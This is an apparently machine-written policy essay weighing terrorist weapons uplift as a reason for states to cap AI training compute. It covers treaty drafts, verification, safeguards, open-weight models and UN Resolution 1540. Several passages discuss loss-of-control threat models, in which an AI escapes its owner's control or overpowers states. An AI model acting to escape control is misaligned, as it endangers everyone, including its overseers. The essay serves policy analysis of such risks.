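# Terrorist weapons uplift as a reason for states to cap AI training compute

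## What a training-compute cap is and what weapons uplift is

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit, binding on the states that accept it, on the number of calculations anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers have been drafting treaties around such a cap since 2023, mainly because they fear that companies will build systems no one can control. Terrorism is a further reason for a cap, because a capable AI model might help terrorists get biological or chemical weapons. Every government wants to prevent that, so advocates of a cap can hope to persuade states that are not worried about losing control of AI. How far that hope is justified depends on what a cap limits and how a model could help a terrorist.

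### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its responses. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, the number of operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works.

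An H100, the Nvidia chip that treaty drafters use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second under realistic training conditions. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that such a cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that stood near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would have taken the sixteen chips six years and ten thousand chips three or four days. In practice, a cap on total FLOP is therefore mostly a rule about who may run large clusters and for how long.

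Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained model can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations (FLOP) in advance. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern that researchers describe with scaling laws. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that most treaty proposals use compute as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Other measures are harder to apply. There is no standard way to score the quality of training data or the design of a model, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for. Governments can also control compute through the supply of chips, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the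 most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

Even so, training compute is only a loose proxy for a model's abilities. Scaling laws are observed trends, and they now cover less of what determines those abilities than they once did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, has become less important relative to reinforcement learning (a later phase that rewards good answers) and to the computing power used when the finished model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing legal thresholds do not address the computing power used to run models. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a threshold, which includes fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of an existing one.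 It still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen.

Training compute is also a loose measure of weapons uplift, because a FLOP count doesn't reflect what the training data covers. Two models with the same count may differ widely in how much information about pathogens they can provide, depending on how much virology was in their training data.

### How a cap would work: two drafts

Miotti and Wasil (2023) offered an early template of a few pages in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It proposed the same draft again in May 2026, in its *Summary* (2026).

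| Draft | Ban on training above | Supervision of training above | Separate ban on post-training above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |

Both drafts set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure on the grounds that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap ships they already had. Other proposals set higher ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts that of Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵ FLOP and Anthony Aguirre's at 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in the two drafts.

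Post-training is any training that follows the first long run, for instance to make a model better at a particular job. Scher and colleagues also count any further work on a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Their ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would stop developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

Laws already set compute thresholds, but unlike a cap, these don't forbid training above them. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since withdrawn, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

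Under the 2023 draft, states would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of hardware. A developer working between the two thresholds would have to show that it follows suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 draft, the state would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute to a technical body before any run above 10²² FLOP. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

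Miotti and Wasil leave most questions of verification to later talks. The parties would promise to negotiate an agency to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing law relies on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Under the detailed rules that Scher and colleagues propose, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. At the declared sites, they could use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to distinguish training from the ordinary running of finished models. If a party suspected a hidden site, the governing council, initially the United States and China, could call an inspection by consensus, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. Scher and colleagues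 think that data centres of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

**Breach.** The earlier draft requires states to rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run and to report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. It leaves disputes to negotiation. The later draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The council may then demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage, seize or bomb the offending data centre, even in a country that never joined.

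A state that accepted the 2025 draft would forgo more capable general models, admit a rival's inspectors to its data centres and accept restrictions on research into better algorithms and chips. Some uses, such as medical technology, could get exemptions, but otherwise the cap would apply to a model for drug discovery or office work as well as to one that a terrorist might want. Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, and the lack of political will to accept them.

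### Weapons uplift

Weapons uplift is how much AI increases a person's or group's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with what they could do without AI. A model that repeats what any university library holds may therefore give a determined chemist no uplift, even if its answers alarm a reader. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. To measure uplift directly rather than just the model's knowledge, Righetti suggested a randomised trial in which some novices work with the model and others work without it.

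People use the word for situations that differ a good deal.

- **A novice reaches a known weapon.** Someone without training tries to make an agent that states or earlier attackers have already made. The model would have to stand in for a teacher, explaining what the published sources leave out and spotting mistakes. Uplift of this sort widens the circle of people who could attempt an attack.
- **An expert team works faster.** The members already have the skills and might succeed unaided. AI saves them time, money or recruits. The number of capable groups hardly changes, but each has a better chance of finishing before the police find it.
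- **Someone creates a novel weapon.** No recipe exists, so the model has to contribute to original research. The result might be worse than any known agent, and it might escape defences and control lists that governments wrote with known agents in mind.

The distinction matters for a cap because the three kinds of uplift probably require different levels of capability. Helping a novice draws largely on existing knowledge, which a fairly modest model might have. Original weapons research seems more likely to need the most capable systems, which a compute cap would restrict most directly. Evidence therefore transfers poorly from one kind of uplift to another, and from one kind of actor to another. A trial with students, for example, is relevant to a lone amateur but provides little evidence about a well-funded organisation with its own laboratory.

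The treaty drafters mention weapons only briefly. Miotti and Wasil cite 2023 US Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who then expected AI systems to enable biological weapons within two to three years. Scher and colleagues list novel biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI, but count misuse among the catastrophes humanity could probably survive. Their main concern is AI that escapes human control.

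### Closed and open-weight models

A government's options for limiting uplift depend heavily on whether a model is closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or host, and people use it only through a service that the company controls. The company sees each request and can refuse to answer, keep records, shut an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights. Anyone with enough hardware can copy the model, run it in private and alter it through further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

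The two drafts treat existing models differently. Miotti and Wasil would have states prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above the ceiling. Read literally, that covers published models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. Small modifications would need no permission, since their draft requires none for training below 10²² FLOP, or about a week of training on the sixteen chips described above.

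### Where a control can act

Upstream limits try to prevent an AI-assisted attack by acting before the model reaches its users. The developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data. States can limit the training run itself, as a compute cap does. Before release, the developer or a regulator can test the finished model and decide whether to publish the weights, offer the model only as a service or hold it back.

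Once people are using a model, its host can apply deployment safeguards, meaning trained refusals, filters and monitoring, as well as access controls, such as identity checks and special programmes for vetted scientists. A plotter also needs materials, and governments and suppliers can use nonproliferation controls to govern the sale of dangerous chemicals, biological samples and laboratory equipment. Together, these three make up the downstream measures. Unlike the other two, nonproliferation controls have the advantage of working the same way whichever model the plotter consulted, even if the plotter used none. Police and intelligence services may still prevent the attack itself, and doctors may be able to contain it.

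### The question for rival states

A cap must address a danger that the states concerned take seriously enough to accept the limits it imposes. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They add that a halt would also reduce misuse, so governments unmoved by the fear of losing control might support it for other reasons. Terrorism is an obvious candidate, since both countries oppose terrorists having biological weapons. For terrorist uplift alone to give rival states enough reason to accept a cap, the cap would at least have to work against that danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for any training threshold: advanced models must need large clusters that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. Applied to terrorism, the second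 condition means that no permitted model gives serious weapons uplift, which becomes harder to ensure as algorithms improve.

The argument against basing a cap on terrorism is that states can serve the same interest without giving up large training runs or falling behind a rival. They can require safeguards on deployed models, restrict access to the riskiest capabilities and cooperate to keep materials from non-state actors. On this view, the interest is real and shared but gives states only a weak reason to accept a cap. The main difficulty with this argument is open-weight models. Deployment safeguards and access controls need a company standing between the model and the user, and a single developer in any country can remove that barrier by publishing a model's weights. States are then left with control over materials and police work, which strengthens the case for acting before release,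 whether on compute, training data or publication itself.

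## The strategic argument that a cap adds little against terrorists

The case against a compute cap as a counterterrorism measure combines several claims, and some have much better support than others. In full, the argument is:

1. Terrorists with AI could attack any state, including the two leading AI powers.
2. A state can deny terrorists a dangerous capability and keep it for itself, so denial costs the state little ground against its rival.
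3. A compute cap takes the capability away from the state as well.
4. Deployment safeguards, access controls and nonproliferation controls remove most of the risk from terrorists, and they cost less than a cap.
5. A state that already has these measures therefore gains little against terrorists by adding a cap.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form, so it is a reconstruction. Three members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, come closest to it. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at Brookings, wrote the opening essay of *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026). Qi Haotian of Peking University, Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, and the American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon replied to him. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy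 (CISS) reprinted the two Chinese replies in *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), a Chinese-language collection by Lu, Xiao and colleagues. These writers were discussing how the United States and China could cooperate against misuse, not compute caps, and participants in such a dialogue have some reason to look for topics on which rivals can agree.

### The shared interest and the price of acting on it

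Hardly anyone disputes that every state is a possible victim. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026), a discussion between Hass and Chan shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chan pointed out that both countries are potential targets. After the meeting, Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said planned talks would aim to keep AI models from nonstate actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that all nations share this interest.

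But states can share an interest and give it different priority. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, describes a rough international consensus that disinformation and cyberattacks are the near-term risks, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are less likely but would have extreme consequences. Qi adds that many developing countries are especially exposed to disinformation, cybercrime and attacks on infrastructure. A government with those priorities might gladly cooperate against hackers but give up very little to prevent a biological attack.

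Zheng explains why states should be able to deny terrorists dangerous AI capabilities without giving up much themselves. The aim, he writes, is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. Terrorist groups are not part of the balance of power between Washington and Beijing, so weakening them doesn't change it. An American company can train its public chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens, and the US military can still use a version without those refusals. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat terrorism and rivalry between states as separate problems. In their strategy, states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and they keep chips and model weights from terrorists much as governments restricted fissile material, which the nuclear powers did without giving up their own weapons.

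Denying terrorists access to AI is harder when it takes more than model refusals and identity checks. Chan wants the two governments to share information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts and the groups they suspect. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the CISS collection, warns that major powers hesitate to exchange intelligence and analytical models because they fear leaks. Chip controls are harder still, because they also hold back the rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, and Sun favours multilateral export controls on powerful models and key equipment. But Sun observes that existing export rules mainly serve technological competition, and Chan expected Xi to seek a limit on American measures that Beijing regards as containment.

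A cap always limits the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues admit that their own proposal would hurt industry and financial markets and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Because a cap binds both parties, neither falls behind merely by complying, but each gives up whatever larger models would have done for its economy and armed forces. The leader also loses its advantage, while a state that trails may welcome a limit on its rival for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Chan judged in May 2026 that neither government was likely to accept binding limits on military AI that constrained its own capabilities. A cap on general-purpose models would limit military models too, so the same reluctance probably applies.

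Qi is concerned about economic development. He wants rules aimed at specific high-risk uses, and prefers stronger institutions and technical safeguards to "broad limitations on capability diffusion". Diffusion concerns who obtains a capability, while a cap limits how capable new models can become. But a cap can also restrict diffusion to latecomers. If existing models can keep running under the cap, a country that has never trained a large one can't use as much compute for training as the leaders already have.

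The claim that less demanding measures remove most of the risk has the weakest support. Chan wants common guidelines for deployed models that restrict help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also want model weights better protected against theft. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees "a small but genuine possibility" that the two countries could agree to screen synthetic DNA or set safeguards for models. None of these writers estimates how much risk would remain.

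O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but asks whether they will be enough. He notes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier, and he expects the measures to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose. Zheng doubts that "quantitative limits or material controls" can stop the spread of AI, because civilian companies and users already hold so much of the relevant technology, often beyond effective state oversight. His doubt counts against a compute cap, which is a quantitative limit, but wide availability also weakens access controls.

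### When adding a cap pays

How much risk the cheaper measures leave behind is a matter of degree, and a small model helps to show how much depends on it. It has four quantities:

- **L** is the loss a state expects from AI-assisted terrorism over some period if nobody takes any measures, counting both how likely attacks are and how much harm they would do.
- **s** is the share of that loss that downstream measures remove.
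- **c** is the share of the remaining loss that a cap removes.
- **K** is the cost of the cap to the state, in the same units as L.

Downstream measures leave an expected loss of (1 − s)L. A cap removes a share c of this, so the state gains by adding a cap if

c(1 − s)L > K.

The state breaks even when s = 1 − K/(cL). If downstream measures do better than that, the cap costs more than it saves.

Suppose L = 100, c = 0.8 and K = 20. These numbers are invented and only show how the result changes with s.

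| Share removed by downstream measures (s) | Loss left | Loss a cap then removes | Result after paying K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | −12 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 56 | +36 |

The cap removes 80 percent of the remaining loss in every row. In the first row it costs more than the loss it prevents, only because so little loss remains. With no other measures, the same cap would prevent a loss of 80 at a cost of 20, which looks worthwhile. An advocate who compares a capped world with an unprotected one can therefore agree with a critic about everything the cap does and disagree only about s. Downstream measures also cost money, but a state that has already decided to have them pays for them with or without a cap.

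The value of c depends on where the remaining risk comes from, because c applies only to the risk that gets past the downstream measures. If that risk comes mostly from models that are already public, or from models small enough to train under the cap, c would be far below 0.8. At c = 0.2, the cap in this example would break even only if there were no safeguards anywhere. If most of the remaining risk comes from larger models that someone will train and publish later, c could be high.

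Trials and recorded plots provide evidence about L, tests of safeguards provide evidence about s, and measurements of how AI capability spreads provide evidence about c. K is harder to estimate because it depends on what a government believes larger models would bring.

### Safety arbitrage

No state can determine s alone, because a terrorist may use a model from another country. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for malicious users seeking the least restrictive system in either country. Zheng calls it "security arbitrage" and applies the point worldwide. According to a brief in Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, many developers abroad have not committed to the standards that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for biological risks. Sun blames uneven regulation, with strict rules in the European Union, more reliance on self-regulation in the United States and little capacity to regulate in developing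 countries.

Suppose that two suppliers offer equally useful models, and that one supplier's safeguards remove 0.95 of the risk while the other's remove 0.4. An attacker who can choose between them can take every question to the second supplier, so the effective s is 0.4 rather than the average of 0.675. With any number of such suppliers, the effective s is the lowest value among them.

If the careful supplier were the only one, a cap would prevent a loss of 4, well below its cost of 20. With both suppliers in the market, it would prevent a loss of 48. Improving the careful supplier from 0.95 to 0.99 would not change that figure. If the careless one improved from 0.4 to 0.8, the cap would prevent a loss of only 16 and would no longer be worth its cost. At these numbers, the argument against a cap holds only if every available supplier reaches at least 0.75.

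Chan's guidelines are meant to create such a floor in the two countries that develop most of the leading models. His May 2026 version is nonbinding, so one developer could undo much of its effect by ignoring it. Zheng thinks an agreement between two countries is unlikely to be enough, and wants them to take their understandings to regional forums and the United Nations. Lu Chuanying goes further and proposes a binding convention that borrows from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and sets minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models.

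The weakest-link calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, the least protected model may also be less capable. If the careless supplier's model gives half as much help, an attacker who chooses it gets 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 of the help that the best model would give without safeguards. The effective s rises to 0.7, and the gain from a cap falls to 24. Second, the attacker still has to get past controls on materials. If the careless supplier's model were just as capable, controls that stopped 60 percent of the remaining risk would raise s from 0.4 to 0.76, and the cap's harms would slightly outweigh its benefits. Open-weight models lower s, however, because a user who can remove a model's safeguards has in effect found a supplier with very low protection.

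A single country that did not enforce a cap could also undermine it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Few organisations can run large clusters, so enforcers would have fewer sites to watch than under a worldwide safeguards regime. But they would still need the cooperation or compliance of every country able to host such a cluster.

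### Why loss of control is different

A state can hold a dangerous capability and still be fairly safe from terrorists, provided that it guards the capability well. It cannot protect itself from loss of control in this way, because a system that acts against the wishes of the people who run it endangers the state that owns it along with everyone else. Identity checks and filters do not prevent an AI from escaping its owner's control, so access controls give an s close to zero for this harm.

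Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if a rogue AI with general human-level abilities threatens humanity's existence, it doesn't matter which country builds it first, and every state has an interest in preventing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same point, that one state losing control of its AI endangers the security of all. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this point to argue against those who want the United States to race. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of a great power. If so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is.

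They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with payoffs of 5 for each side if neither races, and 3 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. The lone racer gets less than it would under mutual restraint because even winning carries a substantial risk.

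Terrorism doesn't reduce the winner's payoff in the same way. A state that builds the strongest model and guards it keeps the whole advantage and adds little to its own terrorist risk. Thieves might steal the weights, but that risk is mainly a reason to protect data centres better. Fear of terrorism is therefore unlikely, on its own, to make a government prefer mutual restraint to a lead in AI.

A cap meant to stop terrorists may also be harder to verify than an agreement on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would make such an agreement easier to check. But if ordinary commercial models can already coach a novice, a cap aimed at terrorists would have to cover models that businesses use every day.

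Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, offer an unusual piece of support for separating the two dangers. Both work at MIRI and later helped to write the 2025 draft agreement. They compare four possible futures and rate the risks in each:

| Future | Risk of misuse | Risk of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The world builds the means to halt AI development, and later halts it | Low | Low |
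| The US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide | Low | High |
| States slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage | Low | Mid |
| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but Barnett and Scher support a halt and still rate misuse low in two futures without one. In the first, a single government keeps advanced AI largely to itself, and in the second, the threat of sabotage slows AI development. Neither is much like the cooperative future that Chan and Zheng want. Barnett and Scher rate misuse high in the future closest to today's world, partly because they expect developers to publish the weights of highly capable models. Their ratings suggest that a halt isn't the only way to keep misuse low, but they don't show that safeguards on company-run services would be enough on their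 own.

### Counting several harms together

Supporters of a cap can object that terrorism never had to justify it alone. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce mass unemployment and geopolitical instability as well as misuse. Even for people who doubt that AI will escape control, Barnett and Scher argue, the ability to stop dangerous development would help against terrorism and other threats to national security. In the model, each harm adds its own term on the left, and the state pays for the cap once:

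c₁(1 − s₁)L₁ + c₂(1 − s₂)L₂ + … > K.

Suppose a cap does 20 units of harm but prevents 8 from terrorism and 15 from everything else. The cap is worthwhile because it prevents 23 in total, though neither benefit would justify it alone. The objection is therefore correct, and a cap can be worth having even if it adds little against terrorists. The less burdensome measures are also limited, since a filter on questions about pathogens does nothing about unemployment or a runaway AI.

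Even under this objection, the benefit of 8 from reducing terrorism can change a government's decision, but only if the government would otherwise narrowly reject the cap. A government that gives the other harms no weight declines the cap because 8 is too small a benefit, while one that assigns 70 to loss of control accepts it with or without the extra 8.

Supporters must also take the benefit and the cost in the sum from the same cap. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP might delay superintelligence without restricting any model that can help a novice with a known weapon. Its cost would be comparatively low, but so would its c for terrorism. A much lower ceiling might do more against terrorists but would cost far more.

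### States that sponsor or shelter terrorists

The argument relies on a clear distinction between states and terrorists, which some governments blur. A government that arms a militia abroad may want the militia to have better weapons. Denial would then work against that government's aims, and it would no longer share other states' interest in it. The government could also run a model without filters for the militia, and deployment safeguards achieve nothing when the host wants to give the dangerous help. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by counting small pariah states as "rogue actors" alongside terrorist groups.

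Qi describes a more ordinary kind of overlap, in which models, data, skilled people, cloud services and open-source tools pass between countries and between public and private hands. He concludes that promises between governments can't work without companies, research institutions and international bodies. He compares this to public health, where professional networks link national authorities with laboratories and private firms to give early warning of outbreaks.

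A cap would restrain a sponsor only if the sponsor joined and accepted inspections, or if other states enforced the cap from outside, which the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. Even then, the sponsor could give its clients a model whose weights were already public. Other states could target the sponsor more directly by denying it advanced chips and protecting model weights from theft, and they could keep training their own models. For small sponsors, then, the objection weakens confidence in deployment safeguards but adds little to the case for a cap.

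A state sponsor of terrorism that was also a leading AI power would be harder to deal with, because outsiders couldn't easily deny it chips. Only a mutual cap with inspections would limit the models it had yet to train. But such a state would have its own weapons scientists and access to weapons materials. The abilities of the groups it sponsored would probably depend more on whether it shared these than on any AI model.

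An attack would be harder to attribute in either case. Chan describes an attacker who makes an attack appear to come from another country. A compute cap would not replace the emergency channel he proposes, through which Washington and Beijing could clarify the source before the crisis escalated.

### Rare attacks with very large losses

The most serious challenge concerns L, because an attack may be very unlikely and yet do so much harm that it dominates the expected loss. O'Hanlon fears that AI might help someone engineer a disease as contagious as COVID-19 and far more lethal. Scher and colleagues suggest that biological weapons may be a case where attack remains much cheaper than defence. They add that attackers could have the advantage for a while even where defenders would eventually win.

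Suppose that such an attack would do harm worth 100,000. If its probability is 1 in 100, L is 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, L is 100, as before, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 10. If downstream measures remove 90% of the risk and a cap removes 80% of the rest, the cap prevents a loss of 80, 8 or 0.8, respectively. Its cost is still 20. A government that finds all three probabilities equally plausible should use the average L of 370. The cap then prevents a loss of 29.6, which is more than its cost, although it would not be worthwhile at the middle estimate. The high and low estimates don't cancel out, because the high one contributes most of the average.

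Defenders of the original argument can reply that a large L makes every other measure more valuable too. At L = 370, raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 would prevent a loss of 18.5. The cap would then prevent only 14.8 more, which is less than its cost, K. If the improvement in safeguards cost less than about 9, it would be a better choice than the cap. K may also be larger than it looks. Chan notes that AI tools for biology could speed the discovery of treatments, so a cap that slowed them might leave the world less able to cope with an outbreak.

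This reply works only while s can still be raised, and nobody can tighten the safeguards on weights that are already public. If an open-weight model kept s at 0.4, a cap with c = 0.8 would prevent a loss of almost 178 at the same average L. That figure assumes the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. Once its weights are public, a cap comes too late, and c is close to zero for the harm that model can do.

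## Resolution 1540 and the record of keeping weapons from non-state actors

Governments have tried for more than two decades to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and their record gives some idea of what downstream measures can achieve. The main legal instrument is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004. It obliges every state to keep these weapons from non-state actors. Its drafters did not have AI in mind, but a government that prefers safeguards to a compute cap would probably turn to it first for a legal basis.

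### From a speech to a binding duty

Before 2004, the treaties on weapons of mass destruction dealt with governments. President George W. Bush called this a loophole that could let terrorist groups obtain the weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN votes to press countries to stop terrorists getting nukes, other WMDs*. In September 2003 he asked the UN General Assembly for a resolution that would tell all members to criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. He repeated the request in February 2004, citing A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had sent Malaysian-made centrifuge parts towards Libya.

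*Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) traces the bargaining that followed. The five permanent members, each of which has a veto, began exchanging drafts in October 2003, at times with a new one every three or four days. Early drafts called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments. This resembled the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition to stop such cargoes that Bush had announced that May. China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the others had dropped the word "interdict".

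Between 16 and 19 December 2003, the drafters made three small changes with large effects. They invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all members. They required states to enforce their domestic controls as well as adopt them. They also extended those controls from materials to "equipment and technology", which Datan thinks could have greatly complicated the resolution because so much equipment has both civil and military uses. This third change is the main reason to ask whether the resolution covers AI.

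Other states worried that the Council was acting as a world legislature, and that the resolution would legitimise the weapons some states already had. The drafters removed the phrase "illicit acquisition", because it implied that some acquisition was lawful, and added two references to disarmament. More than a third of UN members spoke in an open debate on 22 April 2004, and the Council adopted the text unanimously six days later. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role in 2007, and Cuba complained of deliberately ambiguous provisions.

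The vote came only seven months after Bush's speech. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasts this speed with the usual pace of treaty-making, but adds that the resolution does not authorise force and that its effect would depend largely on getting states to implement it.

### What states have to do

The first three operative paragraphs of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) contain the binding duties. The first forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use the weapons. The second requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them.

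The third paragraph of Resolution 1540 requires each state to control the sensitive items a weapon-maker needs. The state must account for these items, secure them in use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. It must police its borders against trafficking. It must also control exports, transit and re-export, check end users, and control the financing and transport services for such trade.

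Most of the resolution's other provisions are encouragement. The Council called on states to draw up control lists, invited those with the means to help others, and urged governments to inform industry and the public of their obligations. It did not define the "appropriate" and "effective" measures it demanded, so a state with a two-page statute and one with a large licensing agency can both claim to comply.

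### How far the precedent goes

Resolution 1540 is the clearest example of the bargain that the case against a cap relies on. The major powers bound every state, including themselves, to deny nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists, but gave up none of their own warheads or laboratories under the resolution. Its prohibitions don't cover scientists who work on weapons under a government's lawful authority. Because the resolution left the balance between the permanent members unchanged, they could agree to it within months, despite disagreeing about much else.

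A supporter of a cap could answer that states had accepted limits on their own chemical and biological weapons before Resolution 1540. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid their parties to possess such weapons, and the resolution's fifth paragraph leaves those obligations in place. Several states also doubted that denying terrorists the weapons would be enough. In the 2007 debate, South Africa argued that only the complete elimination of the weapons would guarantee against their spread.

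But the two conventions ban weapons while allowing peaceful research and industry. A compute cap's equivalent in biology would be something like a limit on the size of pharmaceutical plants, which no treaty contains. So the record offers some support for combining denial with a weapons ban, but much less for limiting the underlying civilian technology.

The precedent also shows that denying weapons to non-state actors burdens some states. At the Council's March 2026 meeting, China opposed the "abuse of export controls" in the name of non-proliferation and Pakistan warned against control regimes that serve political and commercial interests, though neither objected to criminalising what terrorists do (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*, 2026).

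### Does the text reach an AI model?

The second paragraph of Resolution 1540 already covers a person who uses a chatbot while trying to make a nerve agent, just as it covers a person who uses a textbook. The first paragraph forbids "any form of support", so it covers a state that knowingly runs an unfiltered model for a militia seeking such a weapon. Neither case depends on how the law classifies the model.

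Two definitions in a footnote determine whether the resolution obliges states to control the AI models themselves. In one, the UN Security Council defined a "non-State actor" as a person or organisation that does something the resolution covers without a government's lawful authority. A private AI company can meet this description, but training a general model is not an attempt to make a weapon. The company might still "assist" a customer who is making one. But criminal law usually requires some knowledge of the customer's purpose, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone has no particular customer in mind.

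To count as "related materials", an item must be among the "materials, equipment and technology" that relevant treaties and arrangements cover or that national control lists include, and it must be usable for designing, developing, producing or using the weapons. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that China's government also understands the resolution to cover technology. A capable AI model could easily meet the second condition, but so could an ordinary laptop. The first condition is therefore the more restrictive one, and a model counts only if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it.

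A state may add an item to its control list on its own. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Committee that oversees the resolution neither endorses nor requires any particular list. The drawback is that one state's entry probably doesn't oblige its neighbours to add the same item.

The three ways of getting help from a model raise different legal problems:

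| What the user gets | Is it "related materials"? | What national law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Only if a treaty, arrangement or national list covers them | A list entry saying which weights it covers, with rules on storing, transferring and publishing them |
| Access to a hosted model | Doubtful, because the weights never leave the host | Duties on the host to check customers, keep records and block dangerous requests |
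| Advice from a model | Only if the answer amounts to listed technology | A rule on when a model's technical help counts as a controlled transfer, and who is responsible for it |

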